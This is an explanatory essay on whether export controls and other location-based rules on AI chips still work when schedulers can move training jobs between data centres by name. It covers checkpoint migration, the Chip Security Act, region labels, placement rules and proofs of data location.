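# Do location-based controls on AI chips still work when computing jobs can move between sites by name?

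## What does it mean to move a computing job by name?

Location-based controls on AI chips are rules whose effect depends on where a chip is. Some export licences let a chip go to only one country. Some proposals would require periodic checks that the chip is still there, and others would limit the training that anyone may do at one data centre or within one jurisdiction. A chip has to be shipped to a new site, but the work that runs on it can move far more easily. In large computing systems, a user gives a job a name, and software picks the building where it runs and can later pick another. How well location-based controls still work depends on exactly what moves when a job moves.

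The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. A site is one physical data centre, while cloud companies usually speak of a region, a group of data centres close together. A training run is the whole computation that produces or updates one AI model. Engineers measure its size in hours of accelerator time or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Sandor, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Chase*, cite 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 accelerators for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, which would keep ten thousand of them busy for about four months. An accelerator can hold a device key, a secret key inside the chip that it uses to sign messages and prove its identity. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it runs, which someone else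 checks.

### Names, addresses and places

In 1978 the computer scientist John Shoch proposed that, in a network, a name identifies what you want, an address identifies where it is, and a route identifies a way to get there. Saltzer (1993), in *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations*, which first appeared in 1982, found this too coarse and listed four kinds of thing that can have names: services and their users, the computers (nodes) that run them, the points where those computers attach to the network, and the paths between the points. A binding is the current link from one of these to the next. To reach a service, a network has to find a node that runs it, then an attachment point for that node, then a path, and any of the three may have changed since the last time. For a computing job, the relevant binding links the job's name to the physical machines that run it. Remapping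 changes that link so that machines at another site run the job under the same name.

Saltzer gives the example of a table with an entry placing the "Lockheed DIALOG Service" on node 5. Changing the entry to node 6 moves the service, and users still ask for DIALOG. The edit doesn't change which service the name "DIALOG" refers to, with its own management and files, or which computer the number 5 refers to. Renaming the service would be harder, because it would mean changing programs, documentation and people's handwritten notes. Engineers deliberately made the link between the work and the machine easy to change, and this is the link a location rule concerns.

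An address also doesn't reliably show where a computer is. On an Ethernet network, each computer carries a 48-bit identifier, and Saltzer points out that someone can move the computer to another physical location without changing any network record. Names can also mislead about what they identify. On the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, "RADC-Multics" looked like the name of a computing service at the Rome Air Development Center, but it was the name of one port on the network. A region label in a modern machine's address deserves the same caution, because somebody assigned it and it is accurate only as long as that person's records are right.

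In the standards body ISO's reference model of open distributed processing, the chapter *Framework* defines location transparency as a property that "masks the use of information about location in space" when one program finds and connects to another. Users can reach a resource by name without knowing or stating where it is. A service can have this property even if it never moves. The chapter distinguishes it from two stronger properties. Relocation transparency hides a program's move from whatever is connected to it, and migration transparency hides the move from the program itself.

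The system still keeps track of location. Another chapter of the model, *ODP distribution transparency*, requires every interface of a movable program to have a "relocator", which the system must notify of each move. The same chapter allows limits on where a program may go, including "security constraints on the location of the object". Current schedulers also allow such limits. With data-protection law in mind, Sandor and colleagues built software that runs each job only in regions the operator has listed for it. An operator can therefore write a location rule into a location-transparent system, but an outsider who wants to rely on that rule has to trust the operator.

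### Moving train-7 from Virginia to Malaysia

Suppose a company has one site in Virginia, one in Malaysia, and a single control plane, the software that assigns jobs to machines and so holds the bindings. An engineer submits a training run called train-7, with its code, its dataset and a request for 1,024 accelerators, but doesn't specify a location. Engineers at Meta already work this way. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they "simply submit" their training jobs to a global scheduler, which picks the region. The same paper notes that public cloud customers have to pick a region themselves. They therefore know which region a job runs in, but not which building, unless they add their own scheduler to pick the region.

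The control plane finds free accelerators in Virginia and train-7 starts there. A week later electricity is cheaper in Malaysia, or a more urgent job needs the Virginia machines. Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues (2022), in *Singularity*, describe how Microsoft's worldwide scheduler moves a live job, and Sandor and colleagues describe a simpler procedure built on standard tools. Combining the two, the move goes roughly like this:

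1. The control plane finds 1,024 free accelerators in Malaysia.
2. It signals train-7 to stop. The job's workers, the parallel processes that share the computation, all halt at a point where no message between them is still in flight. In Singularity they get there within two training steps.
3. The workers write the job's state to storage as a checkpoint, and the Virginia accelerators become free for other jobs.
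4. The network copies the checkpoint to Malaysia.
5. The control plane submits train-7 to the Malaysian cluster. The accelerators there load the checkpoint, the workers find one another at their new network addresses, and training continues from where it stopped.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Name the engineer uses | train-7 | train-7 |
| Control plane's entry for train-7 | Virginia cluster | Malaysia cluster |
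| Workers' network addresses | machines in Virginia | machines in Malaysia |
| Checkpoint | Virginia | both sites, until someone deletes the first copy |
| Accelerators and their device keys | at their own sites | at their own sites |

The engineer sees the progress counter pause and then resume. In Singularity, even the number of chips can change unnoticed. A job written for 32 workers can run on 16 accelerators, with workers taking turns, while the number of workers visible to its code stays at 32. Shukla and colleagues call the binding between workers and accelerators "dynamic and constantly changing", and users do not have to change their code for any of this.

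The last row of the table matters most for chip controls. The move sent a very large file across the border, but no chips. The Virginia accelerators are still in Virginia, now running someone else's job, and the Malaysian ones were in Malaysia all along. A perfect check on the location of every chip would therefore give the same results before and after the move.

Operators have an ordinary commercial reason to move jobs this way, which is to use cheaper electricity. In one week of European electricity prices that Sandor and colleagues analysed, the cheapest of four regions changed 31 times. In a 24-hour test with six jobs, their scheduler repeatedly moved one training job between two simulated regions and cut the electricity bill by 61% compared with leaving every job where it started. The regions were groups of servers replaying German and Finnish prices, so the test shows that the software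 works but provides little evidence about long-distance links.

A service that answers users' requests cannot pause as train-7 did, so engineers reverse the order. Meta's *A Planet-Scale Computer via GSP* (2025) describes a system that adds capacity at the new site, changes the routing tables, and then removes capacity at the old site. During the move, one name refers to machines at both sites. The system manages services on more than half a million machines, and Meta's stated aim is a private cloud "with regions abstracted away".

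### What has to move besides the name

To the engineer, train-7 appeared to move by name alone. The control plane can change the job's entry in seconds, but the job cannot run in Malaysia until the site there has free accelerators, the job's state and a supply of training data.

Free accelerators are scarce. Choudhury and colleagues report that Meta's training clusters are always full, because low-priority experiments use any spare capacity, and that starting a new job often means evicting another. A scheduler also cannot send work to chips that have not been installed. If export controls keep the number of accelerators in Malaysia small, they also limit how much work can move there, even when jobs can be moved by name.

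The state of a large model takes real time to send. *TierCheck* (2026), a study of checkpointing, counts 14 bytes for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model) in a common training set-up. Two bytes hold the 16-bit value that the accelerators use in most calculations, four hold a more precise master copy, and eight hold two running averages that the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, needs for its next step. A model with 1 trillion parameters then has

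1,000,000,000,000 × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes = 112 trillion bits

of training state. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second needs 1,120 seconds for that, or about 19 minutes. At 10 gigabits a second it takes a little over three hours, and at 1 gigabit a second about 31 hours.

Real checkpoints are close to this. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports one of 1,863 GiB, about 2 terabytes, for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. That is 12 bytes per parameter, because the software leaves out the 16-bit copy and rebuilds it on loading. In this format, the trillion-parameter job would need 16 minutes. The checkpoint also does not depend on how the machines were arranged when they saved it, so the destination can use a different layout.

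These times assume the link carries no other traffic, and they leave out stopping, saving and restarting the job. Shukla and colleagues took 141 seconds to move an 8-billion-parameter job from one set of servers to another, including 98 seconds to send the data through remote storage. They give no separate time for a move between continents.

Whether such a move is worthwhile depends on the link and the motive. The scheduler in *Chase* moves a job only if the saving on electricity exceeds the cost of the energy needed to redo the lost work. In simulations with four regions and models of up to 120 billion parameters, it moved jobs 15 times when the links ran at about 100 gigabits a second. At 1 gigabit a second it moved none, and saved money only by pausing jobs until prices fell. Someone moving a job to avoid a rule would instead compare the delay with the length of the run. In a four-month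 run, 19 minutes is about 0.01 per cent of the time and 31 hours is about one per cent. A slow link would therefore deter a company seeking cheap electricity, but probably not one with a strong legal reason to move.

Training data varies much more from job to job. Meta's data warehouse holds exabytes (millions of terabytes), and its links between regions have about a tenth of the capacity of those within a region. Choudhury and colleagues call moving data on demand "costly and time-consuming", and Meta instead copies data between regions in the background, before any job needs it. Sandor and colleagues' prototype keeps a copy in every region, though they note that a job could also stream its data from remote storage as it trains. Streaming looks easy for a language model trained on text. Fifteen trillion tokens (word fragments) at four bytes each come to 60 terabytes. Streaming that over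 a four-month run would take between five and six megabytes a second, which a good home broadband line could carry. Streaming video, or logs of user behaviour at Meta's scale, would be harder.

### Where distance shows through

*A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), by Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems, makes the classic objection to location transparency. It argues against writing the same code for an object in the same machine's memory and one on another continent, because the two cases differ in four ways: delay, memory access, concurrency (several things happening at once, in no fixed order) and partial failure. Delay is the most obvious difference, since a remote call at the time took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a local one, but they thought it the least fundamental. They conceded that better engineering might one day hide the differences in delay and memory access.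 Singularity does hide the memory difference for the jobs it moves, by restoring data to the same memory addresses at the destination.

Distance sets a minimum delay that engineering cannot remove. Virginia and Malaysia are about 15,000 kilometres apart, and light in optical fibre needs roughly 150 milliseconds for the round trip. Meta's placement system uses a delay limit for each service, typically 1 millisecond within a region, 70 within a continent and 200 worldwide. A service in Malaysia could not meet the continental limit for users in Virginia. An engineer who checks on train-7 twice a day would not notice the delay, but it would slow the job if its workers were split between the two sites, because they exchange results constantly. Choudhury and colleagues found that placing the tasks of one training job in different regions gave "unacceptable performance", so with training methods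 like Meta's the whole job has to move together.

Partial failure is harder to hide. On a single computer, the operating system can detect which component has failed. Between computers, Waldo and colleagues argue, no common agent can do this, and a broken link can't be distinguished from a failed machine at the other end. They describe a program that resends a request whenever it gets no reply, and so causes the same work to be done several times. Schedulers avoid much of this by stopping the whole job before they move it, but a failure can still happen afterwards. If the link to Malaysia drops an hour after the move, a control plane in Virginia cannot determine whether train-7 has stopped or is still running out of contact. If it restarts the job from the checkpoint left in Virginia, two training runs may be active on two continents under one name, and the control plane's table will list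 only one of them.

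## Which AI rules depend on where the chips are?

When the job train-7 moved from Virginia to Malaysia, every chip stayed where it was. Whether the move changes anyone's legal position depends on what makes each rule apply. US export controls mostly apply because of where a chip goes, who owns the company that receives it, or what that company will do with it. The European Union's AI Act and the newer laws in California and New York apply to companies that develop large models or put them on the market, and the location of the chips hardly matters under these laws.

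### Where the chip goes and who receives it

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the country's export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end use or end user within one foreign country. A company can therefore break the rules without moving a chip, for instance by selling its Malaysian accelerators to another firm in Malaysia. Reassigning train-7 does none of these things to a chip. The end user of the Malaysian accelerators is normally the company that operates them, and that company doesn't change.

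The checkpoint is a harder case because software and technology can be controlled items too. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the unpublished weights (the trained parameters) of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Moving train-7's checkpoint to Malaysia would have required a licence if its training had passed that threshold, unless an exception covered the company's own sites. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

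The Diffusion Rule was also the most ambitious attempt so far to ration chips by place. The United States and 18 allies could get accelerators fairly freely, countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none, and most others had national quotas. A large cloud company could avoid the quotas if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the favoured countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. These limits applied to where chips were installed, so a company could have met them and still sent its most sensitive training run to a country outside the favoured group.

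The older Data Center Validated End User programme, which BIS created in October 2024, lets individual operators in eligible countries apply to receive accelerators without a separate licence for each shipment. The application covers the site's physical and network security and its customers, and US officials can inspect the site. BIS learns something about who uses the chips, but it approves the operator and its data centres, and no one needs its permission to start a particular job there.

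BIS loosened its policy on chip exports to China in January 2026. It began to review licence applications for chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. The conditions include independent testing in the United States, customer checks by the recipient, and a cap on shipments of each product to China at half the amount that US customers receive.

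If chip controls depended only on destination, a Chinese company could avoid them by building its data centre in Malaysia. In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to cover this case. A company needs a licence to receive the controlled chips in any country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Because this requirement depends on ownership, a company can't avoid it by moving the chips to another country. A Chinese company might avoid it by renting time on chips that a Malaysian firm owns, because the requirement then depends on where the Malaysian firm is headquartered.

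Other controls depend on end use. In guidance from May 2025, BIS warned suppliers that they may need a licence to ship chips to a cloud provider in any country if they know that the provider will use the chips to train models for a company based in an arms-embargoed country, and that the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This rule takes account of the cloud provider's customer, but it depends on what the supplier knows. A supplier that sold a thousand accelerators to a Malaysian operator cannot see the control plane that later assigns jobs to them.

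### Who develops the model and where it is sold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission.

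The threshold can be checked against a real model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405,000,000,000 × 15,600,000,000,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. If Meta had split the work equally among sites in four countries, each site would have done about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The split would have changed nothing, because the Act counts the cumulative total. Moving the whole run out of Europe wouldn't have helped either, as long as Meta wanted to offer the model there.

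California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning together. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A developer could move its training out of New York and still be covered because people use the model there. All of these laws depend on someone counting the operations correctly, which gets harder when the work is spread over several sites.

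A US rule that did depend on the site could miss a large cluster split between buildings. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any large computing cluster, which it defined as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", joined by a fast network and capable of 10^20 operations a second. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 a second in the 16-bit format common in training, so a site needed about 100,000 of them to meet the definition. A company with 60,000 in each of two buildings 30 kilometres apart would have had no cluster to report, even if it used both for one training run. A separate clause covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would have applied if the run exceeded that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

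### The Chip Security Act

An export licence relies on a promise about where a chip will be, and BIS has few ways to check that promise after delivery. Diversion, moving a chip to a place or owner that its authorisation does not allow, can go unnoticed for a long time. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require some means of detecting it. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to Huizenga's announcement (*UNANIMOUS*).

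The 2025 text, as the House Select Committee on China published it, defined a "chip security mechanism" very loosely, as any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one. The committee's version added a menu of about four options, parts of which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes. Huizenga filed a close relative of that text as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 28 June, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the menu in full:

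- periodic audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for, provided a US company has kept continuous control of them
- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server at a known place (a landmark server) sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply, which limits how far away the chip can be
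- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern

The company statements, which the bill calls "attestations", come from a firm and not from hardware. Commerce chooses which of the bill's methods to require, and may choose differently for different regions and companies. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, praised the bill for "implementing location verification". Under the bill as written, though, Commerce could rely on audits and never require a ping. Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aim, points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that an operator who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

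The mechanism also doesn't have to detect everything a licence forbids. It must enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds. If a company moved chips from Malaysia to Thailand against the terms of its licence, it would break export law, but the mechanism wouldn't have to reveal the move. The requirement covers data-centre chips sent abroad but not chips in the United States, so it would apply only to the Malaysian site of train-7's two.

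The June amendment tells Commerce to study ways of verifying whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. This matters for jobs that move, because a chip that stays in its approved rack while it trains a model for a forbidden customer would still meet the requirement.

The amendment sets these deadlines:

| Time after the Act becomes law | What Commerce has to do, or may do |
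|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips |
| 2 years | Assess stronger mechanisms, then repeat the assessment yearly for three years |
| Up to 2 years after completing an assessment | Require the stronger mechanisms, if it judges them appropriate |

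Rehman notes that the 2025 bill set a deadline of 180 days instead of one year. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones at the end of 2030. Companies have been installing accelerators so quickly that many chips could go abroad before the first deadline. The requirement applies to chips when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them.

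The March and June versions differ most on the reporting duty. The March text requires Commerce's final rule to include a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Under the June text, the rule "may include" one. In both, a failure to confirm triggers the report, after reasonable time for checks and repairs, without proof that the chip was smuggled. This is sensible, since a smuggler's easiest move is to stop the chip from responding. Making the report optional would remove much of its value, because a location check does little for enforcement if BIS never receives the result.

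### Detecting a moved chip and disabling it

Even an accurate report of a chip's location would not disable the chip. If a landmark server detected that an accelerator licensed for Malaysia was too far away to be there, BIS could investigate, prosecute whoever moved it and refuse that buyer's next licence, but the accelerator would keep training models for its new owner. Disabling it would require another mechanism, such as a geofence, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or a kill switch, which lets someone turn it off remotely.

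The Chip Security Act is about detection. Its rules of construction state that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", such as kill switches and geofencing. They also say the Act should not be read as requiring changes to a chip's hardware for location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written to answer Nvidia's objections, says the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the wording is weaker than that. It limits what the Act can be read as telling Commerce to do. It doesn't forbid a manufacturer to build a kill switch, and a neighbouring clause in the June amendment preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law. The clause does not settle whether those powers would let Commerce require a geofence as a licence condition.

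There is a fair case for stopping at detection rather than adding a remote off switch. If a location reading is wrong or a landmark server goes down, a detection-only design would lead to a query from BIS, while a design with an off switch could halt a paying customer's training run. Attackers could also try to use the switch. But detection deters only people with something to lose. A cloud company that hopes to buy chips every year for a decade will care about its next licence, while a shell company set up to buy one shipment probably won't.

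Neither approach would have affected train-7's move, since even a geofence lets chips run inside their permitted area.

### What is in the December 2026 defence bill

The Chip Security Act is most likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved an earlier version of that bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported the same month that the Senate's version had gained the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns exports of advanced chips. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

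Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, released a new text of more than 4,000 pages on 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It contains three chip measures, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe for Reuters: one gives Congress power over exports of advanced chips, another makes businesses track their chips to combat smuggling, and the MATCH Act presses allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A Korean account, Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), gives more of the terms for AI chips:

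- Commerce must refuse every licence to export chips above a set performance level to companies from China and other countries of concern. It can't change the level for 18 months, which keeps out Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least that long.
- For weaker controlled chips, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive of the same chip. Commerce must send Congress the application and the draft licence at least 15 days before approving it.
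- Companies from countries of concern need a licence for remote access to advanced chips abroad, meaning use over a network, usually through a cloud provider, once the use passes a certain size. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, also targets this kind of use.
- Data-centre AI chips exported from the United States must carry security mechanisms for verifying diversion.

Only two of these four, the cap on shipments to China and Macau and the security mechanisms, depend on where a chip ends up. The refusal of licences depends on the buyer's nationality, and the remote-access licence depends on the user's. If the bill passes, US law will rely less on location than it does now, and the remote-access licence will be the first US rule that a cloud customer's nationality and scale of use can trigger on their own.

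As of 9 December the House had not voted on this text, though Shepardson and Freifeld expected a vote as soon as that week. The chip measures would become binding only after the Senate also approved the bill and the president signed it.

### Four changes and their legal effect

The table starts with a training run on an accelerator that its owner lawfully exported to Malaysia, and marks which of four changes can alter the legal position under each trigger. Someone can ship the chip to another country, the control plane can move the job to chips already installed elsewhere, the customer can be in a different country from the chips, or the control plane can split the run among several sites. The table treats the checkpoint as uncontrolled, as it generally is without the Diffusion Rule. "FLOP at one site" stands for a simple cap on the training done in any single data centre, which no law in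 the table imposes.

| Trigger | The chip moves | The job moves | The user is elsewhere | The run is split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's destination (US export licences, Data Center Validated End User) | **Yes** | No | No | No |
| Chip reaching a destination of concern (Chip Security Act, pending) | **Yes**, if it goes to such a country | No | No | No |
| Owner's headquarters (BIS rule of 2023) | No, the licence requirement applies in every country | No | No, the user is not the owner | No |
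| End use (BIS guidance of 2025) | No | No, if the use stays the same | **Yes**, if the supplier knows of a forbidden customer and use | No |
| Remote user's nationality (defence bill, pending) | No, if it stays abroad | No, if the new chips are also abroad | **Yes**, for companies from countries of concern above a certain size of use | **Possibly**, depending on how the rule adds up use at several sites |
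| Developer and market (EU, California, New York) | No | No, if the model is still offered there | No | No, the total counts |
| Capacity of one site (US order of 2023, revoked) | **Yes**, if it takes a site across the threshold | No | No | No, but dividing the chips between buildings does |
| FLOP at one site (hypothetical cap) | No | **Yes** | No | **Yes** |

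## Who knows where a named job really runs?

The engineer who submitted train-7 didn't need to know which country it ran in, but the control plane records which machines run it. How precisely that record locates the job depends on who runs the control plane. A company that schedules jobs on its own hardware can usually trace a job to a rack. A broker that rents from several cloud companies has each company's region label. An open marketplace, where strangers rent out their machines, may have only a network address.

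### Three kinds of control plane

The documentation for Kubernetes, open-source software that many companies use to run programs on clusters, describes how it assigns named work to a machine. A user submits a Pod, the smallest unit of work Kubernetes schedules. A training job usually consists of many Pods. The scheduler rules out every machine that doesn't meet the Pod's requirements, and if none are left, the Pod waits. Otherwise, the scheduler scores the remaining machines, picks the one with the highest score and reports its choice to the API server, the program that handles requests to the cluster. The documentation calls this last step "binding".

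When one company owns both the scheduler and the machines, only its users don't know where a job runs. Singularity's users don't see where in Microsoft's "globally-distributed fleet" (Shukla et al.) their jobs run. Microsoft has to take location into account, because distance between a job's workers slows training. Meta's engineers had the same problem with their global scheduler, MAST. In a talk listed in @Scale's *Scheduler and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024), they describe giving MAST a representation of the network's hierarchy so that it could fit jobs to the hardware. Such a representation shows which machines share a switch, and the company's installation and repair records show which building the switch is in. An outside inspector would need access to those records and a reason to believe them.

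A broker has less information about where a job runs. SkyPilot, which came out of a lab at the University of California, Berkeley, combines a team's accounts at several cloud companies into one pool, as SkyPilot's *Concept* explains. In an example log in SkyPilot's *Provisioning Compute*, a user asks for eight Nvidia A100 accelerators, and the cheapest are in Microsoft's region "eastus", in Virginia, at $27.20 an hour. That region has none free, so SkyPilot tries Google's "us-central1", in Iowa, where the first zone is full and the second has room. The log's only information about location is labels such as "eastus".

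The broker can also move a job that is already running. According to SkyPilot's *Managed Jobs*, if hardware fails, the software deletes the old cluster, sets up a new one in another region and restarts the job there. If the engineer has arranged to save checkpoints, the job resumes from the latest one. If capacity is short, SkyPilot keeps trying other regions and clouds indefinitely. Unless the engineer restricts where the job can run, train-7 could move from Virginia to Malaysia after an accelerator breaks, without anyone deciding to send it abroad.

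SkyPilot starts these machines in the user's own cloud accounts, so each cloud company sees an ordinary customer renting accelerators. If a job runs on Microsoft's cloud in March and Google's in April, neither company can tell from its own records that the two rentals belong to one training run. The broker's records could connect the two rentals, but the user controls the broker.

On an open marketplace such as Vast.ai or Akash, the machines belong to many different owners. To connect a customer to a machine, the marketplace may need only its network address. To find out which country the machine is in, the marketplace can ask the owner or look up the address. The usual lookups draw on registration records and domain names. *A Position Paper on Data Sovereignty* (Peterson, Gondree and Beverly, 2011) calls them a "best guess" that assumes nobody is trying to mislead. An owner can make a machine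 in Malaysia appear to be in Virginia by renting a small server in Virginia and forwarding the traffic through it.

### What a region label is worth

Kubernetes has standard labels for a machine's region and zone. *KEP-837*, a design proposal, describes them as information from the cloud provider that may be critical to scheduling. Kubernetes notes elsewhere that the agent software on each machine sets the labels only if it has this information. *KEP-1659* aimed to define "region" and "zone" loosely enough to give implementers "sufficient freedom".

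Nutanix makes software for private data centres, including a management program called Prism Central. By default, a machine's region label identifies the copy of Prism Central that manages it, according to Nutanix's *Topology Discovery*. That copy can run in a different city from the machine.

Kubernetes' *Assigning Pods to Nodes* warns that the values of the standard labels depend on the cloud provider and are "not guaranteed to be reliable". Its sample rule allows a job to run only in zones called antarctica-east1 and antarctica-west1. The scheduler compares text, so it would accept a machine in Malaysia for that job if somebody had labelled it with either name.

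A label from a large cloud company is still decent evidence of where a job runs. These companies sell regions as a product, and a customer in Washington would notice if replies from "Virginia" took as long as replies from Malaysia. A company that wants to obey a location rule can reasonably rely on the label, but a regulator can't if it suspects the operator, because the operator controls the labels. Kubernetes can reserve certain labels so that a hacked machine can't change its own and attract jobs meant for secure machines, but an administrator can still set those labels to anything.

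### Turning placement into a rule

Suppose the owner of train-7 has promised to keep it in Virginia, and someone tries to move it to Malaysia. The outcome depends on how the owner wrote the promise into the software.

| Placement rule | What happens to the attempted move | Who could get round the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required constraint in the job's specification | Malaysian machines fail the filter, and the job waits for one in Virginia | Anyone who can edit the specification or the labels |
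| Preferred constraint in the job's specification | The job goes to Malaysia if Virginia has no room | Nobody needs to |
| List of allowed regions in a broker | The broker keeps trying within the listed regions | The user who writes the list |
| Region lock for a whole organisation | The service rejects a request for machines in Malaysia | The organisation's owners, or a user with an account elsewhere |
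| Placement log | The job moves, and the log records the new binding | The administrator who configures the log |

Kubernetes checks a required constraint only when it places a Pod. If someone relabels the machine later, the Pod keeps running there. Moving train-7 requires a new placement, so the scheduler checks again if the job still has the constraint. But an engineer could copy the checkpoint and submit it as train-8 without the constraint. The scheduler doesn't link the two names to the same model, so it could place the new job in Malaysia.

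A broker's rules have a similar weakness. A SkyPilot user can limit a job to certain regions, such as Amazon's five European ones, and a setting in SkyPilot's *Advanced Configuration* restricts which clouds the software may use. SkyPilot's *Admin Policy Enforcement* describes a stronger tool, a small program that inspects each launch request and can rewrite or reject it. But in the set-up described there, users turn the policy on by naming it in their own configuration files, so a user could avoid it by deleting a line. SkyPilot can also give a running job credentials to launch more jobs, and does so by default where the server supports it, so a placement rule has to cover jobs that no person submitted.

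A region lock is harder to avoid when someone above the user sets it. MongoDB's database service, Atlas, lets an organisation's owners restrict its clusters to named regions, such as Amazon's us-east-1. Developers then can't use Atlas to create a cluster elsewhere. This works well against mistakes and disobedient employees, but it does nothing to stop an organisation that itself wants to break the rule.

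Logs can leave evidence of a move, though they don't prevent it. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes records of who made each request, when, and what it affected. The operator decides what to record, and if the operator supplies no policy file, the software records nothing. Even a working log can have gaps, because in one mode the software holds up to 10,000 events in a buffer by default and drops any that overflow it. A regulator who wanted no unrecorded placements would ask for the strictest mode, in which a request fails if the software can't log its arrival.

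Kubernetes can also send its log to an outside server as events happen. If an auditor ran that server, the operator couldn't quietly edit the history afterwards. The auditor would still need a trustworthy list of which building each machine is in, since the log identifies machines by name. An operator could also hide a forbidden job by running it on a second cluster that sends no log.

### Proving where data is

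Governments and companies faced this problem with stored data long before they worried about training runs. Cloud contracts often promised to keep files in a particular region, but Peterson and colleagues knew of no storage provider that offered a technical way to prove the files were there. A careless provider might move files overseas to save money, exposing them to foreign search warrants. Some laws put the burden on the company that sent the data abroad. In April 2010, for instance, German authorities told exporters to check certain American recipients more carefully, and held the exporters liable if they didn't.

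The test that Peterson and colleagues proposed in 2011 combines a proof that the provider has the data with a measurement of distance:

1. The customer splits a file into blocks and gives each block a tag, a short code that depends on the block and on a secret key.
2. The provider stores the blocks and tags, and the customer keeps only the key.
3. To check, the customer asks for randomly chosen blocks, times each reply and recomputes the tags.

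Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a customer in Virginia receives a block within 30 milliseconds of requesting it, the block was at most 3,000 kilometres away and can't have come from Malaysia. A dishonest provider can delay its replies to appear farther away, but it can't appear closer. The researchers thought the method might prove, with a well-placed tester, that data was somewhere in the continental United States. Several testers in different places could narrow the area.

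The customer has to time how long the data itself takes to arrive. If the customer checked possession and location separately, a server in Virginia could answer the location test and forward the requests for data to Malaysia. Both checks would succeed, but they would prove only that the data existed somewhere and that a server was in Virginia.

Random sampling makes the test affordable. Suppose the provider has moved 1 per cent of a million blocks abroad. The chance that 300 random requests all miss the moved blocks is

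0.99^300 ≈ 4.9 per cent,

so the customer catches the provider about 95 times in 100. The provider might fetch missing blocks while the test is running. In a simplified model that lets it fetch one block per request, Peterson and colleagues limit its chance of passing to

((n − d + c) / n)^c

where n is the number of blocks, d the number abroad at the start and c the number of requests. With the same figures this comes to about 5.4 per cent, so fetching barely helps. They concede that a proper analysis would need realistic transfer times and costs.

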